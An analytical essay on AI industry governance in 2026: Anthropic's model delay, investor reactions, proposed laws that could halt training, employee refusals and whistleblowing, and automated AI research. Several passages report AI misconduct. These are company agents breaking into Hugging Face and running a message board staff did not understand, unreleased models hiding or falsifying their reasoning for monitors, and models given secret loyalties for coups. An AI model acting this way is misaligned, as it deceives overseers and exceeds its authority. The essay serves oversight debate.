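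Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run the models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so these staff were a small share of the company but a much larger share of the people who can build a frontier model.

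Anthropic's delay is better evidence for the optimists than OpenAI's pauses in the summer. OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into another company. By Amodei's account, Anthropic delayed a model that didn't exist yet because the company's defences weren't good enough. A gatekeeper loses the least by refusing at that stage, but it usually also has the least evidence to justify refusing.

The announced delay may well be one that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus. There, the company reported putting off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other secrets from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If so, Anthropic first explained the delay mainly as protection against theft, then a month later made it part of a campaign to slow the whole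 industry. Both reasons could be genuine, since a stolen model can also escape its developer's control.

The six weeks probably matter less to Anthropic's income than the pause in releases. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports. A draft of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic chose a fairly comfortable time to pause, since it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and a restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Its newest products therefore won't be six months old until May. Holding back releases after that would test the company's willingness to lose money far more than the first few months will.

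Amodei, who announced the delay, can also end it. As chief executive, he has the authority to hold back a training run, and he set the standard that Anthropic has to meet by January. He hasn't given outsiders a test for whether the company has met that standard.

### What the share price can and can't show

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, and closed at $106.45. One day's rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution and that a chief executive can therefore delay a model without fear of them.

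The size of the rise is a reason for doubt. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so an extra $14.57 a share added roughly $260 billion. That is more than 30 times Anthropic's revenue over six weeks, which is about $8 billion at its third-quarter rate. It is hard to see how postponing a model for six weeks could be worth so much. A delay could in principle be worth a lot to shareholders if it prevented a disaster that would wipe out the company. For this to explain the whole rise, investors would have had to put the chance of such a disaster at 14% or more before the announcement, and believe that six extra weeks of preparation removed most or all of that risk.

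Investors were also responding to other things. The same essay called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and a shareholder might like those laws without caring about safety. Investors could also take the news that a company is moving over 100 people to protect its next model as a sign that the model will be very good. Nolan mentions rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company didn't confirm them and some experts thought they were overblown, but traders can act on unconfirmed rumours.

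Growth may have mattered more than any of this. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a calculation that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February but only 4% in September. Revenue can change quickly because customers pay for most of Anthropic's services as they use them. The Irish Times expected the latest growth figures to affect investors' mood unusually strongly, so a hint of faster growth could move the price a great deal.

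The timing of the rise within the day doesn't support the optimistic view either. The essay was out before the market opened, but the shares opened only about 7% higher, according to Nolan. More than half of the rise came later. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest the long essay, or they may have been reacting to something else.

Economists judge whether a price change is unusual by comparing it with the share's normal daily moves, after subtracting the movement of the market as a whole. They usually estimate the size of a normal move from several months of trading, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five daily changes. Even if daily changes follow a bell curve, the true size of a normal move could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five changes. A 15.9% rise might therefore be extraordinary for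 this share, or a rise that large might happen every few weeks.

However, AI shares fell sharply after Amodei first called in September for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him, as Dagens PS reports in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Investors may plausibly tolerate a short delay at one company but fear a long one across the industry. That would explain the difference between the two days, but two days aren't enough to establish it.

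Better evidence would come from many delays at different companies, each announced without other news, with the company's share price compared with those of similar companies on the same day. Anthropic might soon provide one useful case, because if it extends the delay in January and announces nothing else, investors will have to judge the cost of waiting by itself. Investors' behaviour over a longer period would be better evidence than any single day's price. A lender that offered a lower interest rate to a company with stronger safeguards, or a fund that kept its shares through a year without a new model, would be giving up something for caution, whereas the buyers on 30 November gave up nothing.

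### The critics

A campaign against Anthropic was already under way when Amodei announced the delay. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, had published the MisAnthropic Statement, whose central claim was that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* names signatories including the physicist Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and co-founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Oliver Hart, one of the two economists who described amoral drift, also signed. The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatures, according to CAIS's *AISN #86*.

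The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while it raced towards superintelligence, weakened its commitments and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. They cited its dropped promise to pause. CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Some signatories work or have worked for competitors. Some want AI to speed up and others want it to stop, so their statement is more persuasive about Anthropic's reputation than about what Anthropic should do instead.

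CAIS adds that other safety organisations have been reluctant to criticise Anthropic because its leaders helped build the field and provide much of its funding. The founders' pledge to give away most of their equity could leave even fewer independent people willing to say that the founders have made a mistake.

Others think the delay was a commercial move. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule, calling the failure moral restraint, and then asking lawmakers to make its competitors wait. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had made a similar accusation in 2025, when he said Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but concluded that Clark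 and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

Outsiders can't easily test the claim that Anthropic was simply late. They would need to see when the computers, data and staff were ready, and whether the security work caused any delay. An evaluator inside the company could find this out in a day or two, which is one practical reason to have one.

In September, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company said its call concerned models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, and not the models available at the time. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." This is consistent with what Amodei wrote, but it also meant Anthropic could honour its own call for slower progress without holding back anything it was ready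 to sell.

In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including supporting SB 53, delaying a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability, filtering out biology requests very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

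Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier makes others more careful. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the same practice. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi likes the recruiting method but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He thinks Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster in return for safety practices that won't be good enough when they get there, and he rejects that trade.

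thezvi's most important objection concerns a promise in the new essay. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. The promise of 2023 was stronger in this respect. It named tests and safeguards, so an employee could have pointed to a failed test and asked why training was continuing. The promise of 2026 takes effect only when Anthropic changes its mind, and its leaders have more reasons not to do so now than they had in 2023.

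### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason is that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments can endanger everyone, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had given a second reason, which is that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging" without the government's support. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output, even with a good motive. A company can therefore slow down alone and risk falling behind, or agree with its rivals to slow down and risk a lawsuit. A law binding them all would avoid both problems.

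Until 2026 Anthropic mainly asked for transparency, because it thought the risks weren't yet clear enough for precise rules. By June 2026, Amodei was writing that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block*. By November he wanted this power to cover training as well.

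### Who could stop what

A growing number of people outside AI companies can inspect them now or will be able to soon, but very few could halt anything the companies do. Amodei's first proposal in September was to have outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same.

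The comparison with banks leaves out that a bank supervisor's influence comes from working for a public authority that can restrict the bank's business or close it. An embedded evaluator with no such authority behind them can only write a report. thezvi says the companies have been willing to let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. When METR reviewed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. The evaluators had seen that evidence, but the public has to take their word for what it implied.

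The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on companies' consent. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so nobody can use it to stop a company that changes its mind. Illinois has also chosen audits. If an auditor finds that a company broke its own rules, the finding may embarrass the company or help somebody sue it, but it doesn't halt a training run.

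California came closer to an outside stop in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and let the attorney general seek a court order against developers that broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its milder successor, SB 53, is mostly about disclosure. The idea of a required off switch has survived, and this autumn Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that states should keep a role in regulating whether a company can shut down a model.

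Two bills in Washington would give the federal government more power. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. No other part of the government, including the president, could do so. The largest developers would also need an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and larger developers would have to publish a quarterly assessment of the risks of internal deployment.

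The other bill was a draft that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in September. Cimino explained that the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Because an evaluator, an official and a judge would all have to agree, this process would be slower than the FRONTIER Act's, but it would also be harder for a politician to use against a company for other reasons. Calvin thought the draft set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected chiefly that the draft would have overridden state laws without a strong federal standard to replace them.

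Amodei's November principles go further than his company's draft. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless security and safety have improved to match. He proposes a separate waiting period before a new model can be used to build its successors. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause.

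The measures give these powers:

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Who could order a stop | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Only the company itself | Evaluators report but can't stop anything |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only the company itself | Auditors report but can't stop anything |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | A court, at the attorney general's request | Conduct that broke the law |
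| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use or deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated to congressional offices | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A dangerous model with insufficient safeguards |
| Amodei's November principles | Proposed in an essay | The government, on the basis of mandatory tests | Training or deployment above set thresholds |

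Under the FRONTIER Act's imminent-risk test, the Secretary would have to recognise a coming catastrophe in time. This probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's own staff didn't understand what their agents were doing in May and June, and a quarterly report could easily have arrived after the breach. A threshold works more like SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine certification system. If a model reaches a certain level of ability and the developer can't show that its safeguards are good enough, the work stops without anyone having to prove that a disaster is near.

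Someone would still have to set the threshold and run the tests for the limit Pachocki proposed on 22 November. A developer that adopted the limit alone would face the same problem that led Anthropic to give up its promise, so an authority would have to impose it on every frontier company. That authority would also need a way to decide when people could control the systems reliably enough to lift the limit, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure this. Pachocki's own company, OpenAI, shows why the limit couldn't be voluntary. In September he had said that OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

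Courts might act before Congress does. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to prevent what they called an "unlawful path to disaster". California's lawsuit against OpenAI also asks for court-ordered changes. A judge who found that a company was breaking existing law could order it to stop. But judges usually want evidence of a specific harm, and they have little experience assessing a risk that a model might pose after another year of training.

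### Who would gain from the rules

Amodei's critics say that these rules would protect companies like his. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at frontier developers with "armies of lawyers" let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computing) and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, and the burden would fall on Anthropic and a handful of competitors. But a newcomer that grew to that size would face rules that its older rivals had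 helped design and already knew how to follow.

The exemption also creates a safety risk, because as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls, a company below the limits could build one without any of these checks. Anthropic proposes to review the limits every year and eventually to base them on capability. A regulator would then have to test smaller companies' models to see whether the rules applied, which would bring back some of the burden on newcomers.

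A uniform waiting period might favour whichever company is ahead, because every company would keep its place, but followers also learn from the leader's products while they wait. Some critics claim both that Anthropic wants to halt the race to keep its lead and that it wants time to catch up, which are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's motives matter less than what a law would do, because an independent regulator could stop Anthropic too.

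### China

None of the American proposals would bind a developer in China. If American companies stopped at a threshold, a Chinese company could pass it, perhaps with weaker safeguards and with weights that anyone could download. Trump has used this argument to support lighter rules.

The effect of an American delay depends on how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. TechCentral.ie reports that the research institute Epoch AI puts the average gap between closed models and open ones, many of which are Chinese, at about four months. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei describes, but more than a third of a four-month lead. A one-year delay would eliminate either lead.

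This assumes that Chinese companies would keep moving at the same speed. CAIS argues that they would slow down too, because many of them copy American models by training their own on those models' outputs (distillation). If the leading American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy. This would probably provide some extra time, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress comes from distillation and how much from original research.

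Computer chips are a more reliable constraint. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer. Amodei wants to use this advantage by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and by stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips remotely. Existing controls have gaps. A White House official said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had been trained on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

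Better export controls would let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead, but would not restrain them. A government might well adopt the controls and ignore the rest of Amodei's proposal. American developers would then have a larger lead and no outside body able to stop them, and only their own promise would commit them to spending the extra time on safety.

### Who would hold the power

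Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never discusses the officials who could switch it off. Regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, especially when the industry has most of the expertise and hires former officials. In June, Amodei suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as a model because aircraft have to pass inspection before they carry passengers, but the agency relied on Boeing's own employees to help certify the 737 MAX. Licensed AI testers could also come to serve developers if the developers choose them, pay them and decide what they see.

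A regulator with the power to stop a model may also be unwilling to use it. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. The president could not suspend a model himself under the bill, but he could dismiss a Secretary who did. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The government's technical capacity is also uncertain. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, resigned in July after three months in the job.

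Amodei prefers a federal legal minimum that states can exceed, which would help because California might still be able to act if Washington refused. The FRONTIER Act would block state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and several analysts noticed that it would do so before the federal system was ready to replace them. State officials would then stop receiving information about the companies' most dangerous work before any federal official began receiving it.

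## Employees as gatekeepers: letters, refusals and resignations

Officials who can't see inside an AI company depend partly on what its employees tell them. Employees can also act as a check themselves, because a company can't yet build a frontier model without them. They usually see problems first. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team was the first to notice the agents' message board. They have less to fear from dismissal than most workers, because rival companies would hire them.

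A single engineer is rarely a gatekeeper, because a colleague can do the same job. A refusal works when enough people refuse at once or when the few who refuse are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back their chief executive. Employees have had less success when they wanted a company to be more careful.

### Google and Project Maven

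In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

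Nine engineers also got their way that year by refusing to build a security feature that Google needed in order to handle sensitive government data. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed the feature. The engineers didn't need thousands of signatures because they were withholding skills the job required.

Google's employees changed a decision, but they didn't stop Project Maven. The Pentagon gave the work to other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the new principles in a post that cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

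### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity clause. Within days OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

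OpenAI gave way quickly, probably because the policy was hard to defend in public and the company lost little by dropping it. It would have lost much more by meeting a demand to delay a model.

That month Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Both men's departures encouraged others to speak. In June, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), several current OpenAI employees supported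 the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. No company is known to have changed a training run or a release because of the letter. It may have had more influence on lawmakers, who have since adopted some of its ideas.

### A letter that the bosses signed

A letter with far more signatures came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures at first, and Willison counted 1,324 soon afterwards. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

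The signers did not ask their employers to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Since Amodei runs Anthropic and doesn't need a letter to influence it, the letter is better understood as an industry's appeal to government than as a check by staff on their managers.

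Yet many employees were nervous about signing. A copy of the original list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. If people hide their support for a request that their leaders have endorsed, they will probably be even more reluctant to oppose those leaders.

The letter's effect is hard to separate from the breach's. The later article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the companies' summer pauses partly to growing concern among staff. But when OpenAI announced its August pause, it gave the breach and its next model's hacking ability as the reasons. The US government has not set up the international effort the signers wanted. In September it settled for a voluntary accord on companies' internal controls.

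### One researcher leaves and another stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that had over 115 million views by the next day. He gave up a good deal of money by leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI.

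Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he thought a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. In an interview for NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. Each company sees another reaching for the ring, decides that nobody can stop it, and concludes that it had better get there first.

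Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he stayed. According to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about systems that would come from recursive self-improvement.

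The two men agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about what an employee should do about it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and pressing it to improve "voice". He pointed out that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which removes those most likely to press for improvement. This supports Hubinger, because if everyone who shared his estimate resigned, less worried people would do the safety research and advise on releases.

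Staying has a downside too, because a respected safety researcher makes a company more attractive to recruits and easier for the public to trust. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that nobody should be working to make frontier models more capable under present circumstances, because each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi did not agree in August, but was much less confident than two weeks earlier. Irving's argument applies more directly to Coxon, who helped build more capable models, than to Hubinger, who studies how to make them safe.

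Amodei published his first call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. Nothing shows that the resignation prompted the call, and Amodei had already signed the July letter. Anthropic released its next model later that month. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth prominent resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier companies since 2023. The earlier ones drew attention but didn't stop the companies, and Coxon's resignation isn't known to have changed a training run or release.

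### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

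Six days later Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and its pause in releases. It is not clear that its staff prompted either measure. The company had already disclosed a pretraining delay to investors in October, and it said it paused releases because it needed to detect misuse, which is a different problem from a model deceiving its developers. Employees may have argued for both measures in private, but neither they nor the company has said so publicly.

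The report got politicians' attention. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testifying to Congress would let them give details they can't give anonymously to a journalist, but they would need to be confident of keeping their jobs.

### Why staff find it hard to say no

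Shares give employees a financial reason to want the next model. Employees who leave lose any shares that haven't vested, which discourages them from resigning. Vested shares can make resigning easier, because someone who is already rich can afford to leave. Axios notes that earlier researchers who left over safety had mostly worked for years first and had presumably received their shares. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by paying cash instead of shares to the people who assess its models, so that they wouldn't lose money by recommending a delay.

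Confidentiality makes employees' warnings less convincing, because an employee who keeps a promise of secrecy can tell the public how worried to be but can't supply the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. When NPR asked Coxon what he had seen that worried him, he described the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

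The ease of finding another job protects the employee, but it also means that the work often continues elsewhere. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 would have moved the research to another company, and the Pentagon found replacements for Google. Coxon avoided this by leaving the industry, but one pretraining researcher among thousands of employees is replaceable. A walkout by most of the people who know how to run a large training job would be much harder to overcome.

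Such a walkout would require agreement, and staff disagree about what to do even when they agree about the danger. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. He wanted development slowed, rather than stopped, to give researchers time for more safety work. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had one simple demand, and their financial interests and loyalty to Altman both favoured it. Employees who want to slow a company down have to agree on how much and for how long, and usually have to act against their own financial interests.

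### Legal protection for people who warn

Whistleblower laws mainly help employees get information to someone with the authority to act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
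|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Security lapses that could allow theft of AI technology, violations of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
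| Whom can they tell? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act or investigate | Federal officials, Congress or people in the company with similar power |
| Does it protect posts to the public? | No | No |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and to update them monthly on what the company has done about their reports. This is close to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, but it covers fewer people. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, because assessing safety risks may not be part of the job. Even if he did, the law wouldn't have covered his public post.

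The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' message board in May 2026 would have had trouble showing that it threatened harm on that scale. The federal bill has no such threshold. It would also make waivers of its protections unenforceable and let employees fired for reporting seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

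Neither measure gives employees the authority to halt a project. California separately protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but training a risky model is mostly legal, so an engineer who refuses to do it generally can't rely on that protection.

### When leaders no longer need their staff

People who seize power have always needed help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev's government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader wouldn't need to persuade those people to take part in a coup.

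They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on to successors it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons better than anyone who opposed it. This argument concerns leaders who deliberately use AI to escape human checks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if nobody intends it.

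Employees would lose influence over an AI company's leaders once AI agents could do most of the work, even if the chief executive didn't want a coup. Suppose a company needs 700 people to build its next model. Its leaders have to keep most of them willing to work, including many who worry about safety. If it needs only 20 people and a large number of AI agents, the leaders can choose 20 who agree with them.

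In November 2026 the companies couldn't yet replace their staff with AI. Claude already wrote most of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, but the company employed thousands of people and was moving some of its senior staff to safety and security work. It is unlikely to have done so if AI could do all of that work. A mass refusal by its researchers would therefore probably still stop its next model.

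Employees' bargaining power doesn't fall in proportion to how much of the work AI does. If AI writes 80% of the code but people have to check all of it, the company can't continue safely without those people, though its leaders could continue anyway by skipping the checks. Employees therefore keep more power if someone outside the company, such as a regulator, requires human review and can enforce it.

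AI systems that refuse are one possible replacement for human refusal. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models not to assist with coups and having outsiders check them for secret loyalties. Anthropic has adopted part of this idea by telling its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the people who train a model to refuse can usually retrain it, so the protection depends on others being able to find out and object.

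One proposal from the November debates was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would give a few executives exclusive access to them, which Davidson and colleagues think is one of the conditions that would make a coup easier.

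## When AI does the research: who still checks and decides

Engineers who could refuse to build a model can also refuse to approve the work AI does on it. Their approval is a useful check only if they understand the work and have time to review it, and both get harder as AI does more.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its shared systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports of 75% or more from OpenAI and Google. A high share of code doesn't mean that AI makes the decisions, because an engineer might spend a week choosing an experiment and then have Claude write all the code for it in an hour.

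Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads", which is closer to what a gatekeeper would want to know. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the result before approving it.

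In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. People may supervise the agents less closely than this suggests, because someone can intervene without understanding the code, for example by telling an agent to try again after a program crashes.

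All of these figures are self-reported, and each company chose what to count.

### METR's estimate

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

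Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

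Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs to finish.

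METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also found that researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

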